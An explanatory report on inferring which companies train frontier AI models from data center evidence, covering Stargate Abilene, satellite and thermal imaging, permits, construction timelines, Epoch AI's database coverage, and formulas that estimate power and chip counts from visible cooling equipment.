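# Inferring who trains frontier AI models from where data centers are built

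## What observers try to infer, and the steps from a building to a model

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of chips that train and run AI systems. The largest can draw as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Outside observers find them using satellite images, construction permits, utility records and company filings, then estimate how much computing capacity each one holds and try to work out whose it is. Some also infer from the data centers which companies or countries are training frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

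Stargate Abilene, in Abilene, Texas, is among the best documented of these sites. The eight-building campus is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion construction program of OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It can correctly be called the data center of any of three companies. Crusoe, a data center developer, builds the facility. According to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, Oracle's computing rental business.

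### Operator, tenant, chip owner, user

This report distinguishes four roles. The facility operator builds or runs the building. The tenant leases the building or its capacity. The chip owner owns the AI hardware inside. The user is the AI developer whose work runs on that hardware, whether the developer owns or rents it.

At Abilene, Oracle is both the tenant and the owner of the chips. According to Fortune (2025), its finance chief, Doug Kehring, told investors in December 2025 that most of Oracle's capital spending went on equipment for its data centers and that leases covered the land, buildings and power. A $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, finances the buildings, according to Converge Digest.

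Knowing one of these companies is not enough to identify the others. Crusoe builds for OpenAI at Abilene and is developing a separate campus for Google elsewhere in Texas. It is also constructing two buildings and a power plant for Microsoft next to the OpenAI campus, a project that OpenAI had declined, as Newsday reported.

All seven US Stargate sites are meant for OpenAI's work, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists a different set of companies at almost every one. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is building the site and Oracle will own the hardware, while in Milam County a SoftBank subsidiary is building the site and SoftBank will own the hardware.

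A cloud company does not always own the chips it operates. Oracle (2026) disclosed in its results for the quarter to May 2026 that customers had bought the GPUs for some of its large AI contracts and supplied them to Oracle. Oracle also describes its infrastructure as "fundamentally multi-tenant" and says it continually moves capacity between customers, so any record of who uses the chips applies only to a given date.

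### Chips, training and inference

AI chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for rendering images. Nvidia is the main supplier, though Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. A modern AI model is a neural network, which amounts to a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the chips run a batch of data through the network, measure how far off its predictions were, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. The first large training run is called pretraining. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good outputs, adjust the same weights further.

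Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, either for customers or for the developer's own researchers.

People in the field use "compute" both for the capacity of a set of chips, in operations per second, and for the number of operations a task has used, so a site's computing capacity and a model's training compute are different quantities.

Developers have kept raising training compute because more compute has reliably produced better models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that training compute doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly. The computation that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by spending more and using more chips at once.

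During a training run, each update to the weights uses results from many of those chips, so they exchange data constantly. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so developers pack the chips close together. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A frontier training run fills a great many such racks, which need a large power supply and a lot of outdoor cooling equipment.

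A single site also has fewer points of failure than several sites joined by long-distance links. Epoch AI guessed that developers would keep training in one place for another two years, but called this far from clear because training across several locations lets a developer use spare power wherever it is available.

Inference needs fewer chips in one place than training does. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. The copies can run in different places, though a popular service still needs thousands of chips in total. A large campus built for training can also run inference.

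Descriptions of these sites often use three measures. IT power is the electrical power available to servers, network equipment and storage, excluding cooling and other overhead. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak throughput of one Nvidia H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs are thought to use.

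Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 1.02 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity as of November 1, 2026. Oracle confirmed delivery of six of the eight buildings on September 10, and Epoch includes the other two based on a projection. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs per building, or about 400,000 across all eight, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s.

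### The six steps

An observer has to establish six things to get from a construction site to a claim such as "this company trained that model here". Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the evidence for most of them.

1. The site. Satellite images show whether a large building has cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories. News reports and permits help to pin down the address.
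2. Its power. The cooling equipment, air quality permits for the generators and statements by the companies all bear on this. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources before it settled on a figure.
3. The chips. Occasionally a company discloses the type or the number. Otherwise the observer infers both, from the power and from data on which companies have been buying which chips.
4. The chip owner. Company announcements, earnings calls and permit documents are the usual evidence.
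5. The user. Developers and cloud companies announce some of their rental deals, and journalists report others, but the companies often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret.
6. The workload and the model. The observer wants to know whether the chips are training or serving customers and, if they are training, which model. Satellite images and permits are of little help here, and the best evidence is usually the developer's own word.

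Each answer is an input to the next. Where nobody has disclosed a chip count, Epoch AI divides the site's estimated IT power by the power each chip needs, so a power estimate that is 30% too high produces a chip count that is 30% too high. The steps do not always run in order. Epoch AI often guesses the type of chip from who owns the site (a Google site probably holds Google's own chips), so a mistake about the owner can also make the chip estimate wrong.

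A mistake about which buildings belong to a site can affect every later step of the inference. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Microsoft's new buildings at Abilene might meet those criteria, since Crusoe is developing both projects, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its Abilene total. An observer who included them would add 900 megawatts to a 1.2-gigawatt campus and credit OpenAI with 75% more power than it has there. Someone relying on older documents could easily make this mistake, because OpenAI planned to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts before it changed its plans.

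Information also becomes scarcer at the later steps. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database and a user for 71, and it labels each name confident, likely or speculative. The database has no column for the model.

*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), an April post from OpenAI, states that GPT-5.5 "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas". No satellite image could have established that. Before the announcement, an outsider could have known that OpenAI had a very large site in operation and that its first buildings were handling both training and inference, as RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* had reported in 2025, but would have had to guess which model the chips were training.

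Observers have much less information about most sites. Crusoe has applied to Texas regulators to construct two more buildings at Jayton, totaling nearly 1.52 million square feet and $4.8 billion of investment. TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* reports that the applications list no customer and don't show whether Crusoe plans to run the buildings itself. An observer there has a location, a builder and a planned opening in 2029.

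### Why compute governance took an interest in buildings

Compute governance means using computing hardware to govern AI. For instance, a government might require companies to report large clusters of chips, or restrict who can buy them. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the general case for it in 2024.

The paper's argument starts from the inputs to a model: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost, and an outsider has no good way of telling who holds a copy. Chips are physical objects, so they have to be somewhere, an inspector can count them, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment. Only a few companies can make advanced chips. The paper rates the detectability of compute as high, talent as medium, and data and algorithms as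 low.

A second argument is that regulators have a better chance of noticing frontier training than harmful uses of the finished model, because training takes far more hardware in one place. Once a model exists, people can run a copy on fairly few chips, and thieves or the developer itself may spread the weights beyond anyone's control. A regulator that waited for harmful uses would miss many of them. The first mechanism the paper proposes to give policymakers more visibility is estimating developers' capabilities from public information about their compute, much as outside observers do at Abilene.

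Judged on size alone, this case has become stronger since 2024. Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that consumed up to dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Abilene alone is now far above the range Sastry and colleagues described.

Linking hardware to a particular model is harder. The paper rates trained models low for detectability and warns that finding a data center does not identify the models on it. To identify them, the owners would have to monitor and report what their machines are doing, with some loss of privacy, and distinguish AI work from everything else their customers run. The paper also raises the possibility of data centers hidden underground or inside other industrial plants, though it reports no known AI supercomputer concealed that way.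 A regulator who relies on outside observation therefore gets good evidence about buildings and power, but much less about the training run it wants to identify.

### Who is watching

Most people who follow data centers are not interested in training runs. Residents want to know about noise, water and, above all, electricity bills. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that utilities in some regions pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so projected AI demand can raise household bills before construction begins. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) describes two other groups, city-dwellers worried about the climate and AI companies worried that the United States could lose its lead over China if it runs short of energy. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data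 centers.

Investors care about ownership and delivery dates because they want to see Oracle's spending turn into revenue. Commercial trackers sell or publish data on the projects. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, for example, lists the developer, the end customer ("OpenAI (via Oracle)") and how the campus gets its power. Journalists follow the companies' dealings with one another. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, treated Microsoft's decision to take the plot next to OpenAI's as a sign of how far the former partners had drifted apart.

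Research institutes come closer to asking who is training what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its audience and offers them data on capacity, cost and construction dates. Governments have the most demanding questions, since they may want to know what a rival country can train or whether a developer is complying with a rule or agreement.

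Observers all draw on much the same public record, most of which other people created for other purposes. A company lists its diesel generators in an air permit application because generators pollute, and Oracle told investors how many Abilene buildings it had delivered because the deliveries bring in revenue. Neither the permit office nor the shareholders needed to ask which model the chips would train.

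## Finding large AI data centers and following their construction

Epoch AI usually gets its first leads on data centers from company announcements, news outlets, other organizations' databases and social media, and turns to satellite images once it has at least a rough location. Abilene was already on its older list of GPU clusters. Epoch AI learned about Goodnight, another Crusoe campus, from a report by Aterio, and about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. It sometimes finds one site while looking for another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across sites belonging to Microsoft and to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division.

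Permits usually add more detail. US developers typically need building, water and air quality permits, and many local governments put the paperwork online. Even a data center that takes all its power from the grid normally needs an air permit for its diesel backup generators. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, the facility's owner, the blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Other legal documents can also help, such as a tax abatement agreement for the Goodnight data center.

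Grid operators also publish useful notices, since they have to plan for large new customers. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers.

A practiced researcher can search such records quickly. In a post promoting its commercial tracker, Cleanview says that its team took a few hours to find plans for a 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant in West Texas and link the plant to Amazon, and that Amazon later confirmed the details.

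### From a county to a building

Epoch AI had read that some of Amazon's data centers were in Madison County, Mississippi, but knew little else about where they were. Its researchers looked over Google Earth satellite images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

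The search was much easier because the researchers knew the county and the company, and because Amazon had used a similar design elsewhere. Without the county name, they would have had to search a far larger area for a building that looks much like other industrial buildings. In the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database doubts that people can reliably find even very large data centers from images alone. The analyst describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far, because software would need a great many training images and would still confuse data centers with other industrial facilities.

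When Epoch AI can't find a site in the images, it goes back to the documents and uses AI tools to look for a more precise address. A site that isn't mentioned in any permit, news story or announcement would therefore be much harder to find than Amazon's was.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data centers and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, often white roofs. Trucks and loading areas around the edges suggest a warehouse. To confirm a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together.

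AI chips give off so much heat that most operators put cooling equipment outside, on the roof or along the walls. It looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, each 5.5 meters across at a Google data center in Omaha. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, with 24 on each chiller at Abilene.

Backup generators are plain rectangular boxes that stand in regular rows beside the building. They have no fans on top, which helps distinguish them from chillers, and an exhaust stack is sometimes visible.

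A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China, operators often enclose substations in a building, though the cables coming out are still visible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors.

Each of these features is weak evidence on its own. For instance, a substation next to a data hall may serve a neighboring factory. Some data centers also lack one of the features. The standard AWS building has no obvious fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

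What an observer can identify in an image depends on its resolution. The Federation of American Scientists puts the minimum for recognizing a data center's features at 50 centimeters per pixel. Counting the small fans on a chiller takes about 30 centimeters or better. At ten meters per pixel, even one of Omaha's cooling tower fans is smaller than a pixel, but cleared land and new buildings are still visible.

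| Images | Detail | Cost and timing | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, a European satellite program | 10 meters per pixel | Free, with a new image roughly every three days if the weather is clear | Land clearing and new buildings |
| Google Earth | Varies, often fine enough to show equipment | Free, but users cannot choose the date | Searching an area and looking back at past construction |
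| Commercial satellites, such as those of Airbus and Vantor | 30 to 50 centimeters per pixel in the images that analysts use for equipment | From about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, with new images to order | Counting cooling units, fans and generators |

A single recent high-resolution image can cost from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, so researchers without much money often depend on older ones. Publicly available images are therefore better for reconstructing how a site grew than for tracking current activity there.

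### Dating the construction

A data center goes up in a fairly predictable order. Workers clear the land, lay foundations and put up a steel frame. The roof and outer walls follow, then the cooling equipment and substations, and finally commissioning, when engineers test the systems before use. Most of these stages are visible from above, but commissioning happens largely indoors, so it is harder to establish when a site starts operating than when construction began.

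Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible land clearing or building work, using images or permits. To date the start of operation, it looks for official documents or for a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. By default, it assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date until it has evidence of both.

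Many of the operating dates in its database are therefore estimates, made by adding an assumed delay to the date a roof was seen. A company's own date isn't always a good check, because some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power and others when the chips come online.

Gaps between images add error. High-resolution images arrive irregularly, and clouds can hide a site for some time. By the time an observer sees that a campus has passed one gigawatt, it may already be at 1.2 or 1.5.

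Someone who spots a large site while the land is being cleared can expect a year or so of warning before any chips run there. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Crusoe's Abilene site was near the fast end of that range. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) reports that Crusoe began work there in June 2024, finished the first building shell within six months and opened the first 200 megawatts in September 2025, 15 months after it started.

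Before the roof covers a data center's interior, images of the foundations may show the layout of the data hall. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use this layout to estimate the number of rows of racks.

A campus rarely has a single opening date, since its buildings come into use one after another. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Abilene's IT power from 421 to 618 megawatts on October 28, 2026, and to 824 on November 1, according to its *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database. The October change added two buildings about seven weeks after Oracle had reported them delivered, and the November change added the two that were still only projected. The estimate for a given day can therefore lag behind construction or run ahead of it, so anyone using it to work out what OpenAI could have trained that month needs to know which buildings have been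 confirmed.

Images also show pauses in construction. In January 2025, Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of Fairwater, its data center in Wisconsin, and Epoch AI concluded that this phase would probably take longer than planned.

SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of energy projects, argues in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) that land clearing is a highly reliable sign that a project will be finished. The company had identified land clearing at projects totaling 136 gigawatts and knew of only one cancellation among them, a 150-megawatt solar farm. But this figure covers several kinds of energy projects, and a project that has not been canceled may still be years from completion.

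### Checking whether a building is running

An ordinary satellite image shows very little about whether the equipment in a finished building is switched on. Cars in the parking lot only suggest that staff are there. Thermal cameras are more useful because running chips turn electricity into heat, which the cooling equipment releases outside. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a site starts operating and exactly what cooling and power equipment it has.

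On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, which the cloud company Nebius is building to serve Microsoft. Industry data listed the first two buildings, of 50 megawatts each, as operational, with startup dates of October 2025 and February 2026. The first building looked complete, but the cooling units across its roof were uniformly cold. The second was still at the steel-column stage, with workers putting up wall panels.

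Nebius told the Financial Times that it had delivered all the capacity due to Microsoft so far on time, according to in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026), a Greek account of the newspaper's investigation. That account says the first phase was complete by the end of 2025 and the delays were in later phases, but SynMax's report says the first building was idle in March.

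The evidence about the second building is stronger, since a building without walls can't be in operation. The first building is harder to judge, because Nebius may have handed over capacity that Microsoft was not yet using, or the drone may have flown over while the equipment was off. The Financial Times used SynMax's data, so its article doesn't independently confirm what the drone recorded.

Satellites could make such checks possible at more sites. SatVu, a London company, claims that its thermal images, with 3.5-meter pixels, can show when a data center turns on its air conditioning or when a substation begins to emit heat. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the company markets this to investors who want to know about an opening before the operator announces it. SatVu's evidence was an image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, that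 its first satellite took before the camera failed. Mining computers and AI chips both give off a lot of heat, so such an image can show that machines are running without showing what they are doing.

SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful heat signatures would probably be visible at that resolution, but it lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

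### When images contradict the documents

Satellite images can be used to check what companies say about construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements by Khazna Data Centers, a large regional developer, with images of its site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna was planning a 100-megawatt site with 20 data halls, and announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site.

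On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame appears to have been nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It seems unlikely that the company laid the remaining foundations and put up all the steel in the 18 days between the April image and the announcement, especially since the August image shows part of the foundation still bare.

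The opening date also changed. In October 2024 Khazna expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it expected to complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026. The two statements may refer to slightly different milestones, but the images fit the later date far better. Anyone who relied on the first announcement would have counted 100 megawatts of AI capacity in the UAE more than a year too soon.

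xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, to power Colossus, a data center with about 200,000 GPUs, and the dispute was over how many it had installed. The Federation says xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Someone had commissioned a flight to take the photographs, though a good satellite image could also have shown the turbines.

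The Federation calls this a clear violation of xAI's permits. That is its own interpretation, but the count of 35 doesn't depend on it. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12. Comparing a count of large outdoor objects with the number in a permit is one of the more dependable uses of imagery, because it doesn't require modeling what is happening inside the building.

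Little had been built at Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas. Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build what it said would be the world's largest data center. It planned to open the first million square feet by April 2026 and eventually reach 17 gigawatts. Fermi claimed on its website that the first phase of construction was complete.

Cleanview compared images of the site over time. Workers began clearing land in October 2025, but the site looked much the same in April 2026 as in February, and no data center building had started to go up. In February, Fermi's chief executive, Toby Neugebauer, said the company had finished the first phase so quickly that it had paused construction, but on February 25 the company posted a photograph whose caption called that phase "almost complete". "First phase" may have meant preparing the ground, but few readers of the website would have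 understood it that way.

Cleanview sells this kind of monitoring and had an interest in the story, but Fermi's own disclosures support it. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) reports that the company told regulators it no longer expected to have 1.1 gigawatts online by the end of 2026. Its finance chief had said in March that further construction would wait for a tenant and financing. Neugebauer told Axios that he may have been naive about how complex such projects are, and he left the company a day later.

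According to Axios, the lack of a tenant can stop construction because tenants typically design the cooling systems, and the builder needs a final design before work can proceed. A large site that has been cleared but not built on may therefore lack a tenant, though permit problems or equipment shortages would look the same from above. Fermi had cleared the land for Matador and had not canceled the project, but it was at least a year behind schedule, which qualifies SynMax's claim about land clearing.

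### Forecasting delays from images

In April 2026 the Financial Times used data from SynMax to make this kind of comparison across the US. It reported that nearly 40% of data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their completion dates, some by three months or more. SynMax follows each site from land clearing to foundation work and compares its progress with industry norms from IIR Energy, a research firm that tracks public statements and permits and interviews people on site.

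The forecast for the site that OpenAI will use in Shackelford County, Texas, depends heavily on the assumed pace of construction. Vantage, the builder, had said it would deliver the first of ten buildings in the second half of 2026. By early April, according to in.gr, workers had cleared land for six buildings, but only one showed signs of construction. SynMax estimated that the first building would be delivered in December 2026 at the earliest. If Vantage built at the pace of most comparable projects, delivery would slip to late 2027.

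OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building in Milam County, all denied that their projects were late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) presents the images as contradicting the companies. That is too strong for Shackelford County, where Vantage could still meet its second-half target in December if it built unusually fast, as Crusoe had done at Abilene. The images showed how far construction had got in April, but the late 2027 date was a forecast of how quickly Vantage would do the rest.

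Independent sources also indicate that many projects are running late. More than a dozen industry executives told the Financial Times about problems with permits and shortages of workers, power and equipment. As of February, the data firm Sightline Climate had found no sign of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due worldwide in 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline says projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so one that started in March would open in 2027. A white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the financial firm Marex also concluded that up to half of planned AI data centers were behind schedule.

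These studies cover different sets of projects, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. All of them suggest that adding up announced capacity would overstate what developers will have in a given year. An estimate is more reliable if it counts only the buildings confirmed by images or deliveries and treats the rest as plans.

### How much the public databases cover

Epoch AI estimates its database's coverage by comparing the computing capacity at the sites it tracks with the world total in its records of chip sales. When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted an estimate at the time that these sites held about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Coverage had reached 26% by March 31, 2026, or 5.2 million H100 equivalents out of 20.2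 million, according to Epoch AI's June analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*. In September, Epoch AI reported 44% coverage across 86 sites.

The database's estimated coverage of the world's AI compute for December 3, 2026, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Some of the missing compute is in places that Epoch AI doesn't try to cover. With a few exceptions, it leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024. It adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. Cleanview tracks more than 850 planned data centers in the United States alone. Its much longer list is useful for finding leads, but as Matador showed, some of the projects may be years away.

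Smaller sites are probably the largest blind spot. Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 megawatts attract less attention and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Twenty 50-megawatt sites have as much power as a one-gigawatt campus. Smaller data centers may also occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial parks, where none of the usual equipment stands out from above. The database includes some sites below 50 megawatts, so the main problem is finding them, which is harder where local governments don't publish permits.

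Coverage of the biggest campuses is likely to be better than 46%, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites first and journalists are more likely to write about them. According to the June analysis, the database probably captures the true record for the largest single site from 2024 to 2028. The database is therefore a reasonable guide to where a developer could run a very large training job on one campus. It is much less reliable for estimating a developer's total compute, and the absence of a known site is poor evidence that a company or country lacks the chips.

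## Estimating power and chips from visible equipment

Observers can roughly estimate an AI data center's IT power from the same outdoor cooling equipment that helps them recognize the site. Liquid coolant flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which flows to the cooling units outside. The operator needs enough of these units to keep every chip running on a hot day.

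### From fans to megawatts

An image doesn't show how much heat a cooling unit can remove, so Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features an analyst can measure from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. More or wider fans move more air, which carries away more heat.

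Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers need different formulas because they remove heat in different ways. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator and blows outside air over hot coils. A cooling tower exposes hot water to the air and lets some of it evaporate, which cools the rest the way sweat cools skin.

Once the analyst has a capacity for each unit, two short calculations give the power of the building:

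IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than IT equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Because of this heat, the total cooling capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power, though lower than the facility power.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud and internet companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. These are averages over time, and the peak should be slightly higher because hot days require more cooling.

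The choice of default PUE matters most when an observer estimates IT power from a facility's total power, perhaps taken from a permit. A facility with 300 MW in total would have 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, but 214 MW at 1.4.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the cooling formula. The analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The formula gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permitted capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the formula's result.

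This confirms the capacity of the towers, but not the power of the computers inside. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling could support between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building, and its timeline doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare cooling, or some of the building may hold ordinary servers. Either way, applying the formula here without other evidence could have overestimated the IT power more than twofold.

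### Six sources for Abilene

Epoch AI compared six sources on the total facility power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were estimates based on the cooling equipment or the number of chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

That is a judgment about which sources to believe, since the midpoint of the range is about 165 MW. The site's electrical equipment supports a figure near the lower end. Abilene's 200 MW and 1 GW substations would together provide 150 MW for each of the eight buildings.

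Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Oracle later gave investors a figure of 618 MW for the six delivered buildings, which Epoch AI points out is exactly six times 103. The two companies work on the same project and may be quoting the same design figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Still, dividing 147 MW by 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

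Assuming 190 MW per building instead of 147 MW raises the estimate of facility power by 344 MW across eight buildings, enough for nearly 120,000 more GPUs at Abilene's ratio of power to chips.

IT power is also easy to confuse with total facility power. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that the 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings. Their combined IT power is 206 MW, but each building would need 147 MW in total at peak, or 294 MW for both. The on-site gas turbines, five of which were already in place, would have had to supply the remaining 94 MW.

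### From megawatts to chips

The full formula that Epoch AI uses to get from IT power to a number of chips is:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the AI chip alone, which manufacturers usually publish. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI applies a combined factor of 1.74, which adds 0.74 watts for other equipment to each watt of chip power.

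Abilene is a useful test case because Crusoe disclosed the number of GPUs per building, 50,000. The power per chip can be estimated from Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, described the first group of chips there in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the GPU servers.

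1. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 gives 1.91 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server.
2. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 2.18 kilowatts.
3. Dividing Abilene's 103 MW per building by 2.18 kilowatts gives about 47,300 chips, 5% below Crusoe's figure.
4. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s, so the building has roughly 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists 127,000.

The last step uses each chip's theoretical peak speed on 8-bit numbers. For an H100, that is 1.979 quadrillion operations per second, half the 3.958 quadrillion on Nvidia's data sheet, because Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity". This shortcut for skipping zeros doubles the figure but doesn't apply to most uses.

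Nvidia's product names can cause another twofold error. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The power figures suggest that SpaceX also meant single GPUs when it said "processors". At 1.91 kilowatts per GPU, a rack of 72 would draw about 137 kilowatts, which fits the known figure of more than 100 kilowatts. If each processor were a pair of GPUs, the rack would draw only 69 kilowatts.

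### Guessing the type of chip

When no company has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI uses its own data on which chips the owner was acquiring, and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. It assumes that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google one operating in the first quarter of 2026 uses a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip.

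This reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership data comes from analyzing the data centers. For instance, the estimate of how many chips xAI owns relies on the analysis of xAI's sites. When Epoch AI guesses what a building holds, it uses only the ownership data that is independent of such analysis.

At Omaha, the assumed power is the same for all five existing and planned buildings, but the computing capacity changes with the assumed generation of TPU:

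| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

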